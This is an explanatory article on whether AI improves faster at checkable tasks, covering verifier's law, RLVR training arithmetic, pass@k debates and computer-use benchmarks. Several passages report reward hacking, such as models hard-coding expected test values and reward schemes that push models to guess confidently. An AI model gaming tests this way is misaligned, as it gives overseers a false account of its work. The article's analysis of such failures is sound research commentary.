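# Verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks: does AI become reliable faster where its work can be checked?

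## What makes a task verifiable, and what is claimed to follow from it?

In research on artificial intelligence, a verifiable task is one whose result a machine can judge right or wrong quickly and cheaply. An example is fixing a bug in a program that comes with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The suite runs in a few minutes and shows whether every test passes. No such test exists for a consultant's advice on whether a firm should enter the Brazilian market. Experienced people will disagree about the advice when it is given, the sales figures will take years to come in, and even then nobody will know how the firm would have done if it had stayed out of Brazil. Giving such advice is a hard-to-verify task, because its quality can be judged only by experts, at high cost or after a long delay.

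Many researchers think AI systems improve much faster at fixing the bug than at giving the advice because the fix can be checked by running the test suite. Forecasters use this claim to support two opposing scenarios. One is a fast takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humans within a few years, usually after automating AI research. The other is slow diffusion, in which unreliability, the effort of checking and institutions spread AI's effects over decades.

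### Rewards and checkers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn by predicting the next word of large amounts of human text. Companies then train them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring attempts. The score is called the reward. The checker can be a test suite, an answer key, a proof assistant (software that confirms every step of a formal proof) or a second model acting as judge. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* lists the ingredients of RL as a question, an answer to check against, and a signal of how the model's behaviour should change.

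In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling up RL at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that RL on language models had finally worked with verifiable rewards (*Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*). In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic test of correctness, such as whether an answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests. Earlier RL on language models typically relied on people choosing the better of two answers. Douglas said people are rather bad at this and, for example, favour longer answers. By December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the major new stage of training that year, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog.

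Quick, inexpensive checks matter because each one provides little information. Douglas's colleague Trenton Bricken pointed out in the same conversation that a model predicting text gets a signal at every word or so, whereas RL may yield only "won" or "lost" after a whole game of chess. A model trained with RL therefore needs many scored attempts, which a test suite can provide overnight, much faster than a panel of consultants could.

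### Capability and reliability

A system can improve in capability or in reliability, which are easy to confuse. Capability is what the system can do in at least some of its attempts, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds and how predictable and limited its failures are.

Suppose two systems each try to fix the same 100 bugs ten times. System A fixes the same 60 bugs every time and never fixes the other 40. System B has a 60% chance of fixing any bug on any try. Both average 60%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would rank them equal. But B is more capable, because in ten tries it will almost certainly fix every bug at least once. A is more reliable, because its user can learn which bugs to give it, while B could fail on any of them.

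If both users have a good test suite, B can retry each bug until the tests pass, and ten tries are enough to fix a given bug 99.99% of the time, but A gains nothing from retrying. A checker can therefore make up for unreliability when a model is used, whatever its effect in training. The firm considering Brazil has no such checker, so if its adviser is right 60% of the time, the firm cannot tell whether the one report it gets is right.

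Researchers often combine success rate and difficulty in a single number, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. The stated rate makes a large difference. A system that gets each minute of work right with probability 99%, on jobs that a single mistake ruins, would have a 50% horizon of 69 minutes, an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, and a 99% horizon of one minute. Real systems need not fail at a constant rate, but the example shows why a long 50% horizon is evidence of capability and only weak evidence that the system could be trusted to do the job unsupervised.

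### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the name "verifier's law" to the claim that AI improves faster where its work can be checked. He began by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Still others are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

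Wei's "verifier's law" has two parts. The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
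4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better, instead of merely passing or failing them.

The law is a rule of thumb, because verifiability has no unit and so nothing can be strictly proportional to it. Its second part is much bolder than its first. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because a record almost entirely of checkable tasks cannot show how much slower progress was on other tasks.

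In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy drew on the history of automation to reach a similar view. He argued that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the job as a set of rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argued, the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because this determines how much the network can practise. He gave three conditions for such practice: the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

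"Efficient" and "rewardable" largely overlap with Wei's list, but "resettable" adds a new criterion. A program can be restored to its state before the failed fix any number of times, but a firm cannot enter Brazil a second time from the same starting point, with the same rivals and reputation. Even with a perfect measure of success, the consultant's task would allow only one attempt per firm.

In 2026 Karpathy added a second factor, how much AI labs care about a task. Willison quotes him in April of that year attributing the dramatic progress of coding agents to their domains, which offer verifiable rewards and are worth more to business customers, so that the largest part of the team works on them. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, calls the two factors "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is chess, at which OpenAI's GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He thinks the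 improvement came from the large amount of chess data that OpenAI had put into the training set, though some people read it as general progress. He also expects that there are plenty of checkable tasks for which no lab has built a training environment, because nobody would pay much for the skill.

This refinement makes the original claim harder to test. Coding is both checkable and lucrative, so if a model codes better than it writes essays, the reason may be that code can be checked, that coding is lucrative, or both.

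### A matter of degree

Verifiability also depends on what the checker has available. Marking a competition maths problem is trivial with the answer key, but Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking the bare answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. Wei recommends preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand, so that a task that was tedious to check becomes easy to check.

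But the answer key may exist only during training. Kim distinguishes two situations. In one, the problem someone wants solved comes with its own check, so the system can guess and check until it succeeds. Google's AlphaEvolve does this when it searches for the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. In the other situation, the training problems have answer keys but the customer's new problem doesn't, so the model has to apply what it learned in training. System B succeeded by retrying until the check passed, which works only when a check is available in use. Without one, a model can sometimes write its own tests from a plain-language description and look for code that passes them, but this is a weaker substitute because the tests may be wrong too.

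People who call a task "verifiable" may mean any of four things: that competent people agree on what a good result is, that checking the result takes little work, that the check gives an answer quickly, or that the check closely matches what people actually want. A check can fail on the last of these even when it does perfectly on the other three. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maximising the time people spend watching videos. Watch time is objective, easy to measure and immediately available, but it is a poor guide to whether viewers are glad they watched.

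Four of Wei's examples and the market-entry decision come out quite differently on these scales:

| Task | Objectivity | Cost of a check | Delay | Match with what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Complete | Almost nothing | None | Exact |
| Website like Instagram | High for visible functions | Low: a layperson can try it out | Minutes, but hidden faults may surface much later | Partial |
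| Essay | High for facts, low for quality | High: can exceed the cost of writing | Hours or days | Weak: an accurate essay can still be dull or beside the point |
| Diet | High, once people agree on the health outcome | Very high: many people have to follow it | Years | Good in a long trial, worse with short-term measures |
| Market-entry strategy | Partial: profit counts, but over what period? | Very high: the firm has to carry it out | Years | Weak: luck and rivals also move the result |

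A website can have faults that a quick check misses, though Wei treats it as easy to check. Karpathy describes an app he built with a coding agent, where users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment service Stripe. The agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used a different address for each could have paid and received nothing, while anyone who tested the site with one address would have seen it work. Karpathy also regards reward functions in reinforcement learning as unreliable and easy to game, according to The Decoder's article *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. Douglas told Patel that models sometimes pass unit tests by writing the expected values straight into the code, which is an example of reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure.

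Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and for writing he suggests a council of judging models. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that more things are verifiable than it seems if the necessary components of a task also count. For example, the consultant's report may rest on a tariff calculation that can be checked in a spreadsheet, even if people disagree about the recommendation.

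### The claim in full

Arguments from verifiability to the future of AI usually need four premises, and few people state all of them:

1. Checkable rewards speed up capability. Systems come to do more, sooner, where an automatic checker can score their attempts.
2. Checkable rewards speed up reliability too. Systems also become more consistent there, and their failures more predictable and limited.
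3. The gains do not carry over to judgement work, or carry over only weakly.
4. The work that matters, for the economy or for a takeover, lies mostly on one side of the divide.

The first premise has the widest support. Wei, Karpathy and Douglas all hold it, and so does Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said he was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and expected AI to handle coding from end to end within one or two years. (Douglas and Amodei work for a company that sells coding models. They know the training from the inside, and they have a commercial interest in the forecast.)

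The second premise has less support. Neither Wei's law nor Karpathy's three conditions mention consistency. Douglas said that RL can deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop", but that this had really been demonstrated only in competitive programming and mathematics. He and Bricken also disagreed about how much reliability was limiting agents in May 2025. Bricken still blamed agents' lack of "nines", meaning success rates such as 99% or 99.9%. Douglas had come to think that lack of context and the scope of tasks mattered more.

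Karpathy and Amodei disagree about the third premise. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, because skill at unverifiable tasks has to come from imitation or from generalisation that nobody can count on. Amodei says that substantial generalisation from checkable to uncheckable work is already happening. He compares RL with early text prediction. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly, and models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of internet text. He argues that RL is now broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code to many other tasks. Patel objected that if Amodei really believed this, he would not need to single out verifiable tasks. Amodei partly conceded the point. He put the chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said that part of his remaining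 doubt was about hard-to-verify tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

The fourth premise has two opposite versions. If most valuable work looks like the Brazilian decision, the first three premises imply slow diffusion. If AI research itself is mostly checkable, they allow for a rapid takeoff even while AI remains poor at strategy and essays. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) judges that the components needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already exist. He treats creativity as a further step that models may reach if scaling trends continue. People also disagree about how verifiable science as a whole is. Amodei names a CRISPR-like discovery as hard to verify, whereas Douglas expected AI to contribute to a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel,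 reasoning that scientific work has more layers of verifiability.

Patel opened an August 2026 discussion with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by asking whether AI research is verifiable enough to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. Greenblatt argued that this could happen, and Patel argued the sceptical side. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary by a writer closer to Greenblatt's view, interprets Patel as holding that AI learns a skill only from well-specified, verifiable examples of that skill, so progress comes piece by piece and eventually reaches a limit. The commentator thinks this view is wrong even for current systems, and that asking which skills will have training data is the wrong question.

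## How does a checkable reward improve a model, and does it make it dependable?

Training with a checkable reward (RLVR) could make a model more capable, so that it solves problems it could never solve before. It could also make the model only more reliable, so that it solves at the first attempt problems it used to solve one time in five. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these RLVR does.

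### One round of training

Suppose a model is practising on a maths problem whose correct result is known. It writes several answers, each with its own reasoning, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A checker scores each answer 1 if its final result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then computes each answer's "advantage", which is how much better or worse it scored than the model usually does on this problem. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

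Algorithms differ in how they estimate what the model "usually" scores. An older one, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second neural network for this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for RLVR, uses the average of the group of answers instead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula:

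advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
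|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. But if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the round. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the model's success rate is 50%, but in 92% of groups when its success rate is 1% (or 99%). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning are the ones where the model produces no correct attempt to reinforce.

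The checker also checks only the final answer, so a muddled argument that happens to end in the right number gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. Wen and colleagues prove that training still favors sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, suppose 30% of the model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning gives it 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage is then about +1.18 for sound attempts and −0.51 for unsound ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But if a shortcut earns the reward more often than solving the problem properly does, the same formula makes the shortcut more common, which is known as reward hacking.

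When the reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, developers usually penalize the model being trained for drifting too far from its starting version. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without this penalty the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. An exact answer key leaves less to exploit, and several RLVR recipes omit the penalty.

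### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the effect of this training with two numbers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10). If it succeeds on only 1% of attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is still 92%, so a model can have a high pass@256 on problems it nearly always gets wrong.

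The two bug-fixing systems from the previous section both have a pass@1 of 60%. System A, which always fixes the same bugs, also has a pass@10 of 60%, whereas System B's is almost 100%. Pass@k at large k thus measures capability. A wide gap between it and pass@1 is a sign of unreliability, because the model can solve many problems that it often doesn't.

### Does RLVR add abilities or make existing ones steadier?

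Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models were better at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

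After training, the model's success rate was near 100% on more problems and 10% or 20% on fewer, but it was also zero on more problems. The base model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained model could solve from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, though it loses some of the rarer ones, and that it does not create new ways of reasoning.

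Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k overstates the base model's ability, because in hundreds of attempts it will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judging model accepts the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

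This reply explains at most part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and manually checked the reasoning for the hardest solvable questions in one set of maths word problems. The base model answered 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The sample was small and the problems fairly easy, but coding showed the same crossover, and passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible. The stricter measure also relies on a judging model with 8 billion parameters, which can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues did check its verdicts manually.

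Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what it means. They argue from the standard practice of sampling eight attempts per problem in training. If the model gets even one of the eight right, its success rate is probably about 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and can only make the model favour some solutions over others, which harms its performance elsewhere. Pass@256 could therefore fall overall even while the model was learning to solve new problems.

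They tested this in two ways, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model. First they tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Then they trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, pushes the model away from wrong answers even when there are no right ones to compare them with. This version's pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

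That does not necessarily show new abilities. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably only very hard for the base model. For most purposes, however, the distinction matters little. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in three, few users would object to calling that a new ability.

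Later results also fall between the two camps. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems at risk are those the base model usually fails but would solve in enough attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's view, finding that RLVR changes which answers the model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

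*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model that had only learned to predict text, but it merely sharpened what the model knew if the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started their maths experiments from base models and still found a crossover, often at a k larger than 32.

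The evidence suggests that standard RLVR makes a model much more likely to succeed in a single attempt. The model also gains some abilities and loses others, and the losses seem to depend partly on how developers run the training. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Chen and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models, and Yue and colleagues mostly used models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in the far larger training runs at leading AI companies.

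### More consistent on what?

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, RLVR improves reliability. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer gains nothing from a correct solution that turns up once in 200 attempts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 64.5% to 77.5%, which removed more than a third of the failures. Pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%, but that doesn't affect someone who asks only once. The shift in success rates on individual problems towards 0% and 100% also makes a model's failures more predictable, like System A's.

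On AIME 2025, a harder contest, GRPO training raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 7.4% to 10.8%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 53.3% to 46.7%. A user with a good checker and plenty of computing power might therefore prefer the model without GRPO training.

The gain in consistency also has limits. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, success on the training problems climbed from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass through the data, while success on new problems stayed at about 72%, so the model was becoming more dependable only on questions it had practised. Some of the early improvement came from learning to put the answer in a box, where the checker looked for it, rather than from better mathematics. The GRPO model still fails more than one in five MATH-500 problems, which is hardly dependable in the everyday sense.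 Training also left most of the possible gain in reliability unrealised. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that, with every one, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Reliability also depends on how a system fails. If two assistants each can't answer 20% of questions correctly, the one that says "I don't know" to those questions is far easier to work with than the one that always sounds certain. Training with a right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage a model to say "I don't know."

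In the earlier example of eight attempts with two right answers, one of the other six could have been "I don't know". The checker would give it 0 because it doesn't match the key, so its advantage would be −0.58, the same as for a confident wrong answer. Training therefore makes the model say "I don't know" less often. A blind guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model maximises its reward by always guessing. Students guess for the same reason in multiple-choice exams that deduct nothing for wrong answers.

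The remedy in exams is a penalty. Say a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. A guess that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p)λ

Guessing stops raising a model's expected score when its chance of being right, p, falls to λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make a model answer only when p is above some threshold t, the developer should therefore set λ = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%.

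With λ = 1, a group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know" gives advantages of +1.60, −0.73 and +0.44 respectively. Training now makes "I don't know" more likely, as it should for a problem that the model usually gets wrong. However, someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, and a question about a drug dose needs a different threshold from brainstorming. A heavy penalty early in training, when the model is wrong most of the time, may also teach it to say "I don't know" to everything. Every group then has identical scores, and learning stops.

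Another approach is to have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by reporting 70% and only 0.40 by claiming certainty. The model still gains from being right more often, because p² grows with p.

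These calculations show which behaviour a reward favours, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn it. Both methods need a checker to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could use them to train a model to state its confidence honestly about whether a bug fix will pass its tests, but not directly about whether a firm should enter Brazil. The model's honesty would have to carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

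### Checking while the work is under way

If the checker is still available when the system does the job, the system can retry, as System B could. With a perfect checker, ten attempts with a 20% chance of success each give the 89% overall success rate worked out above. In the other 11% of cases, the system reports failure instead of returning a wrong answer.

Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Call the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts f, and suppose it accepts every right one. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Rejected attempts only lead to another try, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is

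p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08), or 71%, of the accepted answers are correct. If only 2% of the model's answers are correct, that share falls to 17%.

| Success rate of one attempt | Accepted answer is right, if f = 10% | Accepted answer is right, if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 99% |
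| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

More attempts don't improve these figures; they only make it more likely that the system accepts some answer, right or wrong. With ten attempts at p = 20% and f = 10%, the system returns a right answer about 69% of the time (against 89% with the perfect checker) and a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Harder tasks need better checkers. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, f can be at most about 1.3% when p is 20%, but only about 0.1% when p is 2%.

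The same arithmetic applies in training. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the checker passes one wrong answer in ten, 83% of the attempts that earn the reward are wrong. Training then reinforces whatever made those attempts pass, such as hard-coding the expected values, which Douglas has seen models do. The share of wrong answers that pass may rise as training continues.

A checker helps most on long jobs. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step job, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time will almost never complete it without checks. With a perfect check after every step and up to ten tries per step, it will succeed more than 99.99% of the time. But if the check passes 10% of wrong steps and nothing catches those mistakes later, the chance that all 100 steps are right falls to 8%, which is far better than without checks but too low to trust the system with the job.

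### Two advantages from one property

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) that companies can train on checkable tasks and use them to measure progress, and that an AI can keep working on such a task as long as it can tell whether it is improving. A typical system first writes a set of tests and then puts a huge amount of effort into passing them. It still makes bad decisions, but most do little harm because a later test exposes them. Greenblatt also suggests having several AIs write separate tests. If two sets of tests each miss one wrong answer in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one wrong answer in a hundred gets past both. However, tests written by similar models may well miss the same errors.

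He sorts tasks into three groups:

- software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, including for the AI as it works
- tasks that a company can readily check for training, but that the AI can't easily check for itself
- tasks that are harder for anyone to check

By his estimate, performance drops much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. If he is right, the larger benefit comes from having the checker during the job, and verifier's law, which is about the ease of training, covers the smaller part of the effect. This is one researcher's impression, drawn largely from his own projects and from demonstrations he has seen. (How large the gap is in measured performance is a matter for the next section.)

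Greenblatt doesn't think the systems are dependable even on easily checked software tasks. He expected that by the end of 2026 they would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on such tasks that require little new thinking, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. He adds that most failures behind a 50% horizon happen because some tasks are harder for the AI than others, and few come from bad luck on a given task. In that respect current systems resemble System A, and retrying won't help with the tasks they can't do.

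A commenter on Greenblatt's post explained the impressive results differently, arguing that the tasks are also easy to split up. Suppose the job is to rewrite an existing program, with the original and a full set of tests available. A programmer with only a few days and little knowledge of the project can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece and confirm that nothing else has broken. A large team of such programmers could finish the job in small steps, though they would make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and their code would be hard to maintain. The commenter thinks AI systems succeed and fail in much the same way. On this view, a job that would take one person a year may require only a few days or a week of sustained competence, and companies shouldn't expect equal success on tasks they couldn't hand to a crowd of newcomers.

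Greenblatt broadly agreed. He accepted that the horizon might be only a few days if measured by the longest piece of work that can't be divided, but said such a system could still speed up AI research considerably.

The two explanations overlap, because tests are a large part of what makes it safe to divide the work. A newcomer can change one piece of a program without understanding the rest only if there is a way to check that the rest still works. But checkable tasks can't always be divided. A proof assistant can confirm a proof that depends on a single idea, but a thousand newcomers with a few days each might never have that idea. Greenblatt himself says that distributed systems and software built around difficult algorithms are much harder to program in small steps. If AI systems did as well on those as on rewriting existing programs, given equally good tests, checkability would explain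 most of their success. If they did much worse, the ease of dividing the work would explain more of it.

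## Have coding and mathematics improved faster than judgement work?

Scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks have climbed very fast since 2024, but this alone doesn't show that AI has improved faster at checkable work than at judgement work. A fair comparison requires testing the same models on both kinds of task, using tasks that take skilled people about equally long and scoring that doesn't favour the checkable ones.

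Scoring is the hardest part of comparing progress in coding and judgement work. Code that passes a test suite gets full marks, even if a colleague would refuse to accept it. An expert reading a consultant's report can mark it down for anything from a weak argument to a competitor left out. If an AI got 90% on the code and 50% on the report, some of the difference would come from the stricter marking of the report.

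Benchmarks also leave out most hard-to-verify work, which is the selection problem that weakened Wei's evidence for his law. A benchmark on market-entry advice could test whether a report quotes the right Brazilian tariff, or whether experts prefer it to a rival report, but not whether following the advice would have made the firm money. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities for future events and score them once the outcomes are known. This tests one kind of judgement objectively, but only on questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon.

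### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, attempted a broad comparison in July 2025. It had already estimated time horizons for software and research tasks, and in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* it extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. The method assumes that success depends on task length like this:

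ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(horizon / task length)

When a task is exactly as long as the model's 50% horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks it averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. For the many benchmarks that publish only one overall score per model, METR assumed the same slope and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. METR warned that this method can go badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks.

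| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, software, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by time between failures | Doubling about every 20 months |
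| Questions about videos | None: length barely affects difficulty | Not measurable |

Nearly all the tasks in this table are checkable. METR acknowledged that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. It also acknowledged that they mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The study therefore can't show that judgement work lags, though it does show that checkable domains can differ by a factor of as much as 100.

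Self-driving improved most slowly. It is the only domain whose data came from real use instead of a benchmark, and the only one that METR measured by time between failures, which is closer to reliability than to capability. Either difference might explain the slow improvement, but one domain isn't enough to tell which.

### Computer use was checkable and lagged anyway

OSWorld, one of the benchmarks in METR's study, gives a model a working desktop and a small job, such as changing a document or a setting. A program marks the result pass or fail. By Wei's criteria, these tasks are well suited to training, yet the best models' horizon in early 2025 was only a couple of minutes. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it, so clicking can't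 have been the only problem.

Scores then rose sharply. On a corrected version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0%, which Skila AI compares with a human baseline of 72.4%. By August 2026, the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, was 90.2%.

Those jobs take a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) introduced 108 much longer ones, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a guide to the company's rules, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them to bank records, find an employee number in an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Ordinary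 programs award about 88% of the marks, and a judging model with yes-or-no checklists awards the rest.

Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the older benchmark, completed 20.6% of the new tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The completion rate can be much lower than the partial credit because a system must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. A system that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with 95% probability would complete only a quarter of its tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse on longer tasks, completing 20% to 24% of those under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes.

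Later systems have done better, by their makers' own reports:

| System | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Original June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | not given | Subset that runs offline |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | Subset that runs offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |

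The two GPT rows come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the two below them from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. The conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the direction is clear enough, and partial-credit scores have been well above completion rates. In November 2026, *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that agents still did much worse than people on long tasks across six kinds of device and system.

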